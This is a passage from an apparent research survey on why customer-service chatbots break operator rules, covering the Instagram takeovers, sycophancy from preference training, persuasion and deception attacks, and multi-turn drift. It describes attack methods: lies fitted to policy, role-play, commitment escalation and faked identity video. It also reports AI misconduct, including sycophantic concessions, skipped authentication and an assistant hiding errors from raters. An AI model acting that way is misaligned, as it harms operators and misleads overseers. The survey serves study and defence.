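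They would also need the system prompt. If it required the model to establish ownership before starting a reset, the model broke that rule as well, and Meta's statement that the tool worked as intended would be too generous. Meta had a commercial reason to protect its AI's reputation, since it had just introduced a customer service chatbot for other businesses. Even so, the failed check is the better explanation on the public evidence, because the case for persuasion rests mainly on the verbs reporters chose.

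### What the chat window contributed

A web form with the same bug would also have let strangers take over accounts. But a conventional reset page usually offers to send a link to contact details already on file and has no field for a new address, whereas a chat window accepts whatever the user types. The chatbot could pass a stranger's address to the recovery system, and the account's security then depended on that system rejecting it.

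The Next Web overstates the reliability of human agents when it argues that one would have verified the caller's identity. Attackers fool human agents too, as Goldin pointed out, and the same article recalls that thieves used to bribe telecom employees to get valuable usernames. But a person who receives many similar requests in a week may become suspicious. A chatbot normally handles each conversation separately, so it would not have noticed a pattern across thousands of near-identical requests. Other software would have had to monitor for one.

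Chat also made the theft easy to learn and quick to repeat. Earlier methods required a convincing phishing message, an accomplice at a phone company or access to the victim's email. The videos on Telegram were enough to teach this one, and Meta had advertised that its assistant usually answered in under five seconds. The attackers did have to deceive some other systems, with tricks that didn't depend on persuading the chatbot. They disguised their location, and The CyberSec Guru reported that some used AI-generated video of the victim to pass an automated identity check.

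Several victims told 404 Media that they could not reach a human to get their accounts back. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its automated agents had increased the number of people recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada by 30% in 2025. In its December 2025 announcement, however, Meta described this as a rise in the relative success rate and attributed it to a wider set of changes, including better recognition of familiar devices and optional selfie videos. Meta was then still testing the support assistant on Facebook, so the figure shows little about how many people the assistant has helped since its launch.

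## Why does training for helpfulness leave a chatbot open to persuasion?

The people who took over Instagram accounts barely had to persuade Meta's chatbot, but Anthropic's staff repeatedly talked Claudius into discounts. The evidence only partly supports a common explanation for such concessions, which is that developers train chatbots on judgments of which replies people prefer, and people like it when others agree with them. In most of the data, raters only weakly prefer agreement, and some concessions that look like eagerness to please happen because the chatbot cannot check what a customer tells it.

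### How preference training works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good replies, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine replies to each prompt drawn from a set of about 33,000. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings, then adjusted InstructGPT to write replies that the reward model scored highly. AI models now make some of the comparisons. For Claude 2, people judged which replies were more helpful and an AI model judged which were less harmful, according to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023).

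The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and the scores of two replies A and B imply how often a rater would choose A:

P( A preferred to B ) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B) )

Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 0.85 means about 70%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that raters actually made. The chatbot's own training then tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

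E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ] − *β* · KL( *π* ‖ *π*₀ )

*x* is the conversation so far, including the system prompt, and *y* is a reply to it. The chatbot in training is *π*, a probability distribution over possible replies, and *π*₀ is the same model before this stage. E is the average over training conversations and over replies drawn from *π*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the chatbot has changed from *π*₀. It is the average of log( *π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*) ) over the chatbot's own replies, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The positive number *β* sets how heavily this change is penalized. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this penalty, the chatbot may exploit the reward model's errors.

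The formula has no separate term for whether a reply is true or whether the operator would approve of it, so truth and operator approval count only as far as they affect the score.

### A rater who cannot see the records

Suppose a passenger wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket and writes that he bought travel insurance with it. The chatbot looks up the booking, which shows no insurance, and writes two replies for a rater to compare. In reply A, it apologises for the trouble and confirms the refund. In reply B, it tells him that the booking shows no insurance and asks for his certificate. The rater can read the chat but not the airline's records. To her, the customer seems polite, his story seems plausible, and reply B suggests that the company may have lost his paperwork. Say 70% of raters choose A.

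The reward model learns to score A about 0.85 higher than B. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the solution that ideal training would reach, which in the notation used here multiplies the odds of A against B by e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/*β*). If the starting model chose A over B 20% of the time and *β* is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 5.4 and A's share reaches 58%. A stronger penalty, with *β* at 1, would hold A's share to 37%. If the raters had seen the booking and 90% of them had chosen B, A's share would have fallen to 0.3% with *β* at 0.5.

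One comparison changes little, but over thousands of them the model learns to produce replies like the preferred ones, which accept the customer's account and solve the problem. Training also gives the model no reward for heeding a record that contradicts the customer. Most customers are presumably honest, so accepting their account usually leads to the right answer, and raters have little reason to discourage the habit.

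Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their example, an assistant that installs software can hide its error messages, and training teaches it to do so if raters take a clean log as a sign of success. Training on such feedback favours whatever looks best to the rater. When the resulting model is not the best one, it makes its results look better than they are, sacrifices some performance to make a good impression, or both. The proof assumes an idealised rater, but Lang and colleagues expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

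### Does it produce sycophancy?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when that means being inaccurate or departing from its instructions. Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its answer. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

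The researchers then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of replies that Anthropic's raters had compared. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred, although no single feature changed the odds by much, and raters also favored truthful replies. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive endorsement of a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. These endorsements were unusually polished, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. Human raters, whom the researchers barred from using the internet or other fact-checking tools, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

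Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against this reward model, but using the reward model to pick the best of several replies reduced others. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so imitating human text and example replies must have contributed.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that such mixed results arise because optimisation amplifies the reward model's existing bias on each prompt. They used questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, agreement scored higher on average. Selecting more strongly for reward increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. The questions were built to invite agreement, so the percentage may differ in ordinary conversations.

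In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o more sycophantic. An update that reached all ChatGPT users by 25 April made the model flatter people, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and started withdrawing the update the next day. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model had done well in OpenAI's tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy.

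That update included several changes, so the effect of any one of them is hard to isolate. But it fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy grows when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. An operator that trained its chatbot on customer satisfaction scores would be using the same kind of rating.

How much raters favour validating replies depends heavily on who they are and what they are asked to judge. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta researchers, provides the best evidence against a uniform bias. It graded how far replies validated the user in three large sets of human comparisons. In the Anthropic data, which Sharma and colleagues had also used, the preferred reply was more validating 35.5% of the time and less validating 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points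 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and only 1.5 in a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this preference for validation came from cases where the user was right. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, however, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, while the international annotators slightly favoured the less validating one.

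AI judges can also introduce a bias towards agreeing with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading criteria for 20 desirable qualities, and the criteria for "supportiveness" penalised replies that challenge the user. They then trained a small model on each set of criteria and another on its opposite. When the user should have been corrected, models trained on the original criteria agreed 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The effect is small, and the researchers had chosen qualities likely to produce it.

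### How sycophantic are models in 2026?

Newer models mostly pass the older tests for sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran three kinds of test question from Sharma and colleagues' era on four recent models. It found no sycophancy in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, question type and prompting method, though the samples were small.

Harder tests still find plenty of sycophancy. In *FIGS* (2026), which uses conversations of several turns, GPT-6 Astra failed 27% of the sycophancy cases, Claude Fable 5.1 failed 49% and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64%. Most of the failures by the first two models fell into the mildest grade. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found almost no change between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, despite the large gain in reasoning ability. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, by its own measurements, Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than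 its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6.

These figures are not a ranking. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven leading models, in which some scripted users asserted the opposite answer and others only expressed doubt. How easily a model gave way to one kind of pushback predicted almost nothing about how it handled the other. Some changed answers were also improvements. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped a right answer without any working.

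Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, unwarranted agreement occurred in 34.2% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and in 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. This difference matters more for customer service than the averages do, because a customer set on a refund is likely to sound closed to disagreement.

### Competing objectives

A chatbot has to satisfy several aims at once, and these can conflict. *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of how users get around safety training, calls this problem "competing objectives". Training penalises a model both for refusing harmless instructions and for producing harmful content, so an attacker can phrase a forbidden request to make refusing it look like a failure to follow instructions.

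When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness to the user first in the training comparisons, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what it really cared about. It left the harder design decisions to later work, and current models are trained on a wider mix of signals.

A service chatbot faces the same conflict with smaller stakes. Its system prompt may tell it both to be helpful and to follow the policy, and those instructions conflict when a customer wants an exception. Helpfulness probably starts out with more weight, because thousands of comparisons have taught the model what a helpful reply looks like, while it may have first encountered this airline's rule on certificates in the prompt. A model may also have had far more practice in refusing dangerous requests than in refusing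 a discount. Claudius fit this pattern, refusing requests for dangerous instructions while giving away stock.

### Do classic persuasion techniques work?

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested whether persuasion techniques that work on people also work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They used two requests that the model was supposed to refuse, one to insult the user and one to explain how to make a restricted substance. They drew on seven principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (the claim that others already do it) and unity (a sense of shared identity). For each principle, they wrote a version of the request that used it and a matched version that did not. Over 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33.3% of requests that did not use a principle and 72.0%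 of those that did.

Commitment worked best, with the model complying every time after it had agreed to a milder request of the same kind. The compliance rate without that earlier request is less certain, since Meincke and colleagues give it as 19% for the insult but as 10% in their summary of results.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated their earlier work with newer models that reason before they answer. They ran 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The requests involved six regulated substances, chosen because the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

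| Principle | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% |

Every principle raised compliance in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The overall rise of 16 points is well below the earlier rise of 39, but the requests also differed, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Some models' reasoning included statements that the user was trying to flatter them.

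In the middle column, compliance without any persuasion ranged from 19% to 57%, depending only on how the researchers worded the matched request. That spread is wider than the effect of any principle, so much of what looks like social influence may be general sensitivity to wording. Meincke and colleagues also warn against reading the results as a ranking of techniques.

The experiments also cannot show that preference training is the cause. Meincke and colleagues suggest that human text contains many examples of people deferring to experts and keeping their commitments, and that raters then reward polite, cooperative replies. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after preference training, but they did not have both versions. They also did not test discounts or refunds. The commitment result may be partly due to the earlier agreement remaining in the transcript,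 an effect the next section covers.

### Or is the chatbot simply unable to check?

A chatbot may accept a customer's story because it cannot check it, not because it is trying to please. If a passenger writes that he is too ill to fly, the chatbot may have no tool to test the claim, and a human clerk with the same screen would also have to believe him or refuse him. Attackers can exploit this without charm or pressure if they know which fact would make their request legitimate.

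In airline tests by Nakash and colleagues, a simulated customer who just asked for something forbidden got it in 42.5% of attempts. Escalating emotional appeals succeeded in 50%. An attacker that had studied the policy, made false claims to fit it and left out disqualifying facts succeeded in 70%. With four attempts at each of 20 scenarios, emotional appeals gained only six extra successes out of 80, while deception gained 22. This rough comparison suggests that eagerness to please was not the main weakness, since pleading worked much less well than lying. However, the deceptive attacker also used a planning system, so part of its lead may come from preparation.

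The agent could have exposed some of the lies in those tests, such as a claim to have bought insurance, by checking a record, but it either didn't check or ignored the result. In the simulated shop, Nakash and colleagues required the agent to authenticate customers before sensitive actions and gave it a tool for doing so. Attackers still got GPT-4o to act without authentication in 6.7% of attempts, and Qwen2.5-70B, a Chinese open-weight model, in as many as 46.7%. Inability to check can't explain those failures, but eagerness to please or carelessness about procedure might.

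The public cases divide in a similar way. Competing objectives and sycophancy fit three of them better. DPD's chatbot had no claim to verify when a customer asked it to swear, no hidden fact could have made it sensible to sell a Tahoe for one dollar, and Claudius resumed its discount codes within days of announcing their end. Inability to check claims better explains the forged board minutes in the newsroom, the invented votes in Anthropic's office and the shopper who posed as a dealership manager. It also fits the Instagram takeovers. The British shop's 80% discount could be sycophancy, but the evidence is too thin to say.

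Preference training may also explain why a chatbot that can check the records sometimes doesn't. As in the insurance example, raters who never see the records cannot reward a reply for matching those records.

### What refusing costs honest customers

A chatbot can avoid all these failures by refusing everyone who might be lying, but it would also refuse some honest customers. Suppose 1,000 people claim a refund and 50 of them are lying. If a stricter chatbot stops 80% of the liars and wrongly turns away 10% of the honest customers, it blocks 40 false claims and 95 genuine ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the refunds and on how easily a refused customer can reach a human. Ashley Beauchamp, for example, couldn't reach one at DPD when he was trying to find his parcel.

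*FIGS* measured this trade-off in general conversation by including cases where the user deserved agreement or reassurance. A prompt that stressed facts cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64% to 7%, but raised its failures to give deserved validation from 5.5% to 41.8%. Another prompt reduced sycophancy failures less, to 24.9%, but left only 0.9% of deserving users without validation. Changes in training can have a similar side effect. When Claude Sonnet 5 became less sycophantic, Anthropic also recorded slightly more replies that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. No comparable measurement seems to exist for refunds or account recovery, where a wrongly refused customer loses money or access.

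## Why do the failures appear only in some conversations?

A chatbot's weights don't change during a conversation. If it refuses a refund in turn 1 and grants the same refund in turn 6, the difference must come from the text added to the transcript in between or from randomness in how the software generates each reply. Researchers have proposed several ways a growing transcript could weaken a refusal. They have measured some of these well, but mostly on tasks unlike customer service.

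### Company rules over several turns

*PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on the kind of rules that operators write. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA picked 30 industries and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write ten policies for each. An online school's policy, for example, might forbid its assistant to edit students' essays, which most chatbots do readily. The researchers kept 1,100 prohibitions from the 300 policies, all of which a reader can check from the conversation alone. The chatbots had the policy in their system prompt but no tools, so the tests cover only what they said, not actions they might have taken.

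Each model went through three kinds of test. In the first, a prohibited request came as a single message. In "simple" conversations, two to four permitted requests came before a prohibited one on a related topic. In adaptive attacks, one model planned up to five strategies for getting the chatbot to break each rule, and another wrote the messages, adjusting them to the chatbot's replies for up to seven turns. GPT-4.1 graded the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5, an explicit violation, counts as a failure here.

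| Model | Single message | Simple conversation | Adaptive attack (any of five strategies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |

For five of the six models, a few turns of ordinary conversation left the failure rate unchanged or slightly lowered it. Length alone therefore had little effect in these short chats, and the content of the attacker's turns must explain most of the remaining difference in failure rates.

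The last column overstates the contrast because it counts a rule as broken if any of the five strategies worked. GPT-4o broke 25.1% of the rules at least once. If only one strategy worked against each of those rules, the average attacking conversation succeeded 5% of the time. That is still 25 times the rate for single messages, but each conversation also gave the chatbot up to seven chances to break the rule. Spread over seven replies, 5% is about 0.7% per reply, or between three and four times the single-message rate. This is the lowest rate consistent with the data, and the true rate is probably much higher.

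Most violations happened by the fourth turn, and they became less likely with each turn after that. This is partly because the rules that were easiest to break had already been broken. Role-play, invented stories and requests disguised as routine paperwork worked best against GPT-4o.

The grading was imperfect. Two people labelled 26 of the replies to adaptive attacks, and they agreed only moderately with GPT-4.1's labels (0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and more with each other (0.73). They rejected some supposed violations because the chatbot had produced only generic or fictional information, so the true violation rates may be lower. All six models are also more than a year old.

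### A refund dispute in four stages

A conversation can go wrong without any obviously bad turn. Suppose a shop gives a full refund on a £240 coffee machine if the customer reports a fault within 30 days, and offers only a repair after that. One customer's machine is seven weeks old, and she has never contacted the shop. If she simply asked for her money back, the chatbot would offer a repair.

| Stage | What the customer does | What the chatbot does |
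|---|---|---|
| Opening | Describes the fault and asks about the rules | Explains the 30-day limit correctly |
| Story | Claims she reported the fault in the first month | Apologises that nobody followed up her report |
| General question | Asks what a customer who reports in time is owed | Answers, correctly, that it is a full refund |
| Request | Asks for the refund | Pays £240 |

The polite apology grants the customer nothing, but it treats her report as fact. The answer to the general question would be right for any customer. By the last stage, the transcript contains an acknowledged report and a rule that entitles her to the money, so paying her looks routine. The chatbot applies the 30-day limit correctly, but the event she reported never happened.

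A supervisor reading the whole transcript might approve the refund too, because an honest customer could have written the same messages. To catch the error, someone has to check the shop's contact records, and no single turn gives an obvious reason to check them.

### The chatbot's own earlier replies

After the apology, the model is continuing a conversation in which the chatbot has already accepted the customer's story. Acting on the story is a more natural continuation than suddenly doubting it. Experiments confirm that a model's own words affect its later answers, though not always in the direction this explanation implies.

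Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the effect in 22 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each conversation contained a yes/no question, an answer that Armstrong had inserted as the model's own, and then a different question about the same thing. The model might first have "said" that chess is a sport, for instance, and then have to judge whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong compared two versions that differed in exactly one token, the inserted answer:

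*κ* = *ℓ*( second answer | first answer was yes ) − *ℓ*( second answer | first answer was no )

Here *ℓ* is the log-odds of yes, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. If *κ* is 0, the first answer had no influence on the second. If *κ* is 1, an earlier yes multiplied the odds of a second yes by about 2.7 compared with an earlier no.

The inserted answer shifted later answers in every model. Armstrong removed at least 83% of the effect by suppressing a single pattern in the model's internal activations, which is strong evidence of a common cause within each model. But *κ* was negative for some pairs of questions, and changing only the system prompt reversed how one model used its earlier answer. So an earlier concession changes the odds of another, but it does not always raise them. The questions were about opinions, and nobody had told the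 models to follow a policy.

Mistakes seem to reinforce themselves more consistently. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) edited the histories of long tasks to vary the number of past errors. More past errors led to more later ones, beyond what length explained, and larger models were no less affected. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models had one of their own tool calls fail and received the error message. They then repeated exactly the same call in 19% of cases, although none would have chosen it before the failure. Having the call in the transcript explained most of this repetition, and the meaning of the error message explained little.

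The commitment effect from the previous section, where a mild concession made a stronger one more likely, fits this pattern, though learned social behaviour could also explain it. Either way, an early concession can harm the operator more than it appears to.

### Do early instructions fade?

The system prompt's influence might shrink as a conversation grows, because the prompt stays at the top of the transcript while new messages are added below it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested this by letting two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French. At each round the researchers swapped in a test question, and a short program scored whether the answer still followed the instruction.

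Across 200 such conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B, a 2023 Meta model, gradually stopped following its own prompt. It even began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never seen but whose effects were visible throughout the transcript. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its prompt.

Li and colleagues suspected the attention mechanism, through which a model weights earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so the system prompt's share at step *t* is

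*π*(*t*) = sum of *α*(*t*, *i*) over all tokens *i* in the system prompt

where *α*(*t*, *i*) is the weight on token *i*. In the part of a smaller Llama model that they plotted, this share stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. An even spread of attention would have produced a smooth decline with every added token instead.

Li and colleagues measured the drop in attention, but they acknowledge that its role in causing drift is a hypothesis. They tested it indirectly by raising the system prompt's share of attention from *π* to *π*ᵏ, with *k* between 0 and 1. With *k* at 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The 70B model then followed its instructions better but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation also helped.

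Later measurements suggest a slower and more limited decline. In *SEQUOR* (2026), models received an instruction in the first turn and had to follow it for 50 turns. Accuracy fell by up to 12% but was still fairly high at the end. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in both rewriting tasks and τ-bench's simulated service conversations, and that reminders could change that level.

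Fading also cannot explain violations in which the model still mentions the rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Okamoto, Erol and Erol had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant, with an environmental regulation that favoured certified but expensive suppliers. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the model mentioned the regulation and recommended an uncertified supplier anyway. Most of these chats were very short, so the rule had no time to fade. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) tests for the same behaviour in longer conversations, where a model can restate its constraints correctly and still break them.

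Fading is therefore most plausible in very long chats, such as those between the newsroom and its vending machine, where Anthropic and Andon Labs suspected it. It is a poor explanation for violations that occur within four turns.

### Early assumptions that nobody rechecks

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database or solving an arithmetic problem. The models received each instruction either whole or in pieces, one piece per turn. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when the same pieces were listed in a single message, so rewording the instructions did not cause the drop. Performance fell even when the conversation had only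 two turns.

The models tended to guess at missing information, give a full answer too early, and then build on that answer even when later information contradicted it. In the refund dispute, the customer's supposed report is similar to that early answer, because everything after the apology depends on it.

Results from Laban and colleagues help explain why the failures appear only in some conversations. They ran every instruction ten times. In multi-turn conversations, the best runs got only about 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to around 50 points out of 100. The model could usually still do the job, but whether it did depended on how the conversation started. A different word in an early reply can change the second turn and eventually the outcome. Making the replies less random hardly helped.

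The comparison with a lying customer is still conjecture, because in these tests the model made the unchecked assumptions itself, the simulated users were cooperative and there was no policy to break. The remedies may also differ. GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the instruction in pieces, 76.6 when a final message repeated all the pieces, and 93.0 when it received the whole instruction at once. Repeating everything the coffee machine's owner had said would only repeat the false claim.

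In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the diagnosis. They argue that the models misread what the user wants, and they recovered much of the lost performance by addressing that mismatch. If they are right, the performance loss is less relevant to manipulation, because a customer demanding a refund is clear about what she wants.

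*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,500 simulated complaints about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery or ride services, in which the customer reveals the full story only gradually. Agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint, and handled it much better when they had all the customer's information at the start. Qwen3-32B offered 40% more goodwill money than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but handled the complaints less well.

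Some conversations avoid the problem because their turns do not depend on each other. When Laban and colleagues had two models translate a document two sentences at a time, neither did noticeably worse than when given the whole text at once. The same is probably true when a customer asks about opening hours, then delivery, then sizes. A refund claim is riskier because eligibility depends on facts collected over several turns.

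### Too few conversations in training

Models may handle long conversations badly because they were trained on few of them. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the published recipes for training open models rely mostly on single exchanges. To measure the effect, the paper compares a model's answer to a question at the end of a conversation with its answer to the same question asked alone, and a judge model chooses the better one. If a model handles both equally well, the judge should choose the answer from the conversation about half the time.

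GPT-5 Chat's later answer won 40.2% of the time, GPT-5.2's won 47.6%, and Qwen 3 8B's won 53.2%, so not every model shows the gap. Graf and colleagues then trained an early version of Olmo 3 7B, a model with public training data, on 10,000 additional multi-turn conversations, and its score rose from 30.1% to 42.9%. This form of training also lowered its scores for following instructions and for general knowledge. Adding the conversations at a later stage, when the model learned from preferred and rejected replies, largely avoided these declines.

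*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports a stronger result on the problem that Laban and colleagues described. The researchers trained small models to answer a request spread over several turns as they would if it came in a single message, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance. The weakness therefore seems to come at least partly from training, and developers can reduce it.

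Neither experiment tested whether such training makes a model keep an operator's rules. Varshney and colleagues suggest that it might, because developers mainly use single exchanges to teach models to refuse, but they did not train a model to test this. Large companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also publish too little about their training data for outsiders to tell how far the shortage applies to them.

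### Drift away from the assistant character

Training also teaches a model to play a particular character, the helpful assistant, and a conversation can draw it into playing another. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three open-weight models. The researchers had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost, and recorded its internal activations. They then took the difference between the ordinary assistant's activations and the average for the other characters, and used it as a scale of how assistant-like a reply is.

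Simulated users then held conversations of up to 15 turns with the models. The models stayed close to the assistant end of the scale during coding and writing help, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Practical questions and well-defined tasks kept them in the assistant role, so an ordinary refund dispute probably causes little drift of this kind.

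The model mostly responded to the user's latest message rather than drifting gradually, although earlier turns had shaped that message too. The latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one.

This kind of drift most likely leads to broken policies through role-play. When Lu and colleagues assigned a model a role in the first turn, a position further from the assistant was associated with more harmful answers in the second. Keeping the activations within their normal range cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without reducing the model's ability, which suggests that drift contributes to the failures. Drift may also help explain why role-play worked so well against company policies, and why a vending machine that had adopted a Soviet identity stopped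 charging. But no one has reported such measurements for either case, and the harmful requests in Lu and colleagues' experiments did not involve prices or refunds.

### When a refusal holds

A refusal can influence later replies, just as a concession can. In two-turn tests by Okamoto and colleagues, a purchasing assistant that had first recommended a certified supplier stood by its choice 80–100% of the time when an employee neutrally asked it to double-check. Assistants that had broken the rule often corrected themselves. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model, instead dropped correct answers and kept its violations.

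Assistants that had obeyed the rule under pressure were also more likely to keep obeying it later than those that had obeyed without pressure. An early firm refusal may make later refusals more likely, or the pressure may have filtered out the conversations in which the model was already close to breaking the rule. A request to double-check is also a mild challenge. In another test, where the rule was worded mildly and breaking it carried only a small fine, a single message with an urgent deadline was enough to reduce compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models.

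The effect of conversation length depends on the model and the subject. *PASK* (2026) tested how well assistants recognised what users needed over up to 60 turns. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 85.6 in the first four turns to 89.2 in turns nine to twelve, while GPT-5 Mini's fell from 86.7 to 70.3 over the longer interaction.

Failures can be just as uneven in real use. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions between older adults and a voice assistant and found no drift in 289 of them. In sessions on physical wellness, the share of drifting replies rose from 3% at the start to 38% about two-thirds of the way through. In sessions about the person's past, it did not exceed 6% in any tenth of the conversation. Service agents' failures also cluster by task, as the next section describes.

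### Why tests of single messages miss this

A test with isolated messages measures how a chatbot replies when only the system prompt precedes each message. The chatbot would pass such a test on the last message in the refund dispute, because without the earlier turns it has no acknowledged report to act on. It would also pass on the other three messages, because its replies to them are acceptable.

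Adding earlier turns is not enough to reveal the failures if someone has written those turns in advance. Varshney and colleagues tested simple multi-turn conversations and found hardly any more failures than with single messages. Graf and colleagues used a strong model's replies for the earlier turns, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out any concessions the tested model would have made itself.

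Fixed test conversations also go out of date. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, found that newer models passed almost all of a set of fixed tests from February 2024. One test checked whether a model would wrongly give in when a user disputed a correct answer. A tester that learned from the target model's replies still produced failures in 45%, 19% and 77% of attempts on three kinds of task. Because such a tester searches for weaknesses, these rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would run into failures.

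*PersonaChatBench* (2026) is closer to the refund dispute. Its customer service part has 132 cases, each with a written policy, tools and a simulated customer, and the agent can send up to 24 messages in a conversation. Twelve of the customers misremember a fact that is in the records, and in five cases the correct action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing. The benchmark grades whether the agent reached the outcome the policy prescribes, regardless of how reasonable each reply was.

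## How often do service agents break their rules under pressure?

In the most recent published test, *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), manipulative customers at a simulated shop got three leading models to make a forbidden tool call in 6% to 13% of conversations. In 2025, GPT-4o took forbidden actions in 70% of attacks at a simulated airline, but in only 2.5% at a different simulated shop. Much of this spread comes from differences in which rule the attacker wanted broken, what the attacker knew and what the researchers counted as a failure, so no single rate describes service agents in general.

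### A test with cooperative customers

Security tests for service agents often build on τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark with 115 tasks in a simulated shop and 50 in a simulated airline. In each task, GPT-4 plays a customer, following instructions that the agent never sees. The instructions specify the customer's identity, wishes and preferences in enough detail that the policy allows only one outcome. Yao and colleagues then compare the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced, and check that the agent gave the customer any required information.

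This scoring is quick and objective, but it misses some violations. An agent still passes if it issues the right refund without first asking for the required confirmation.

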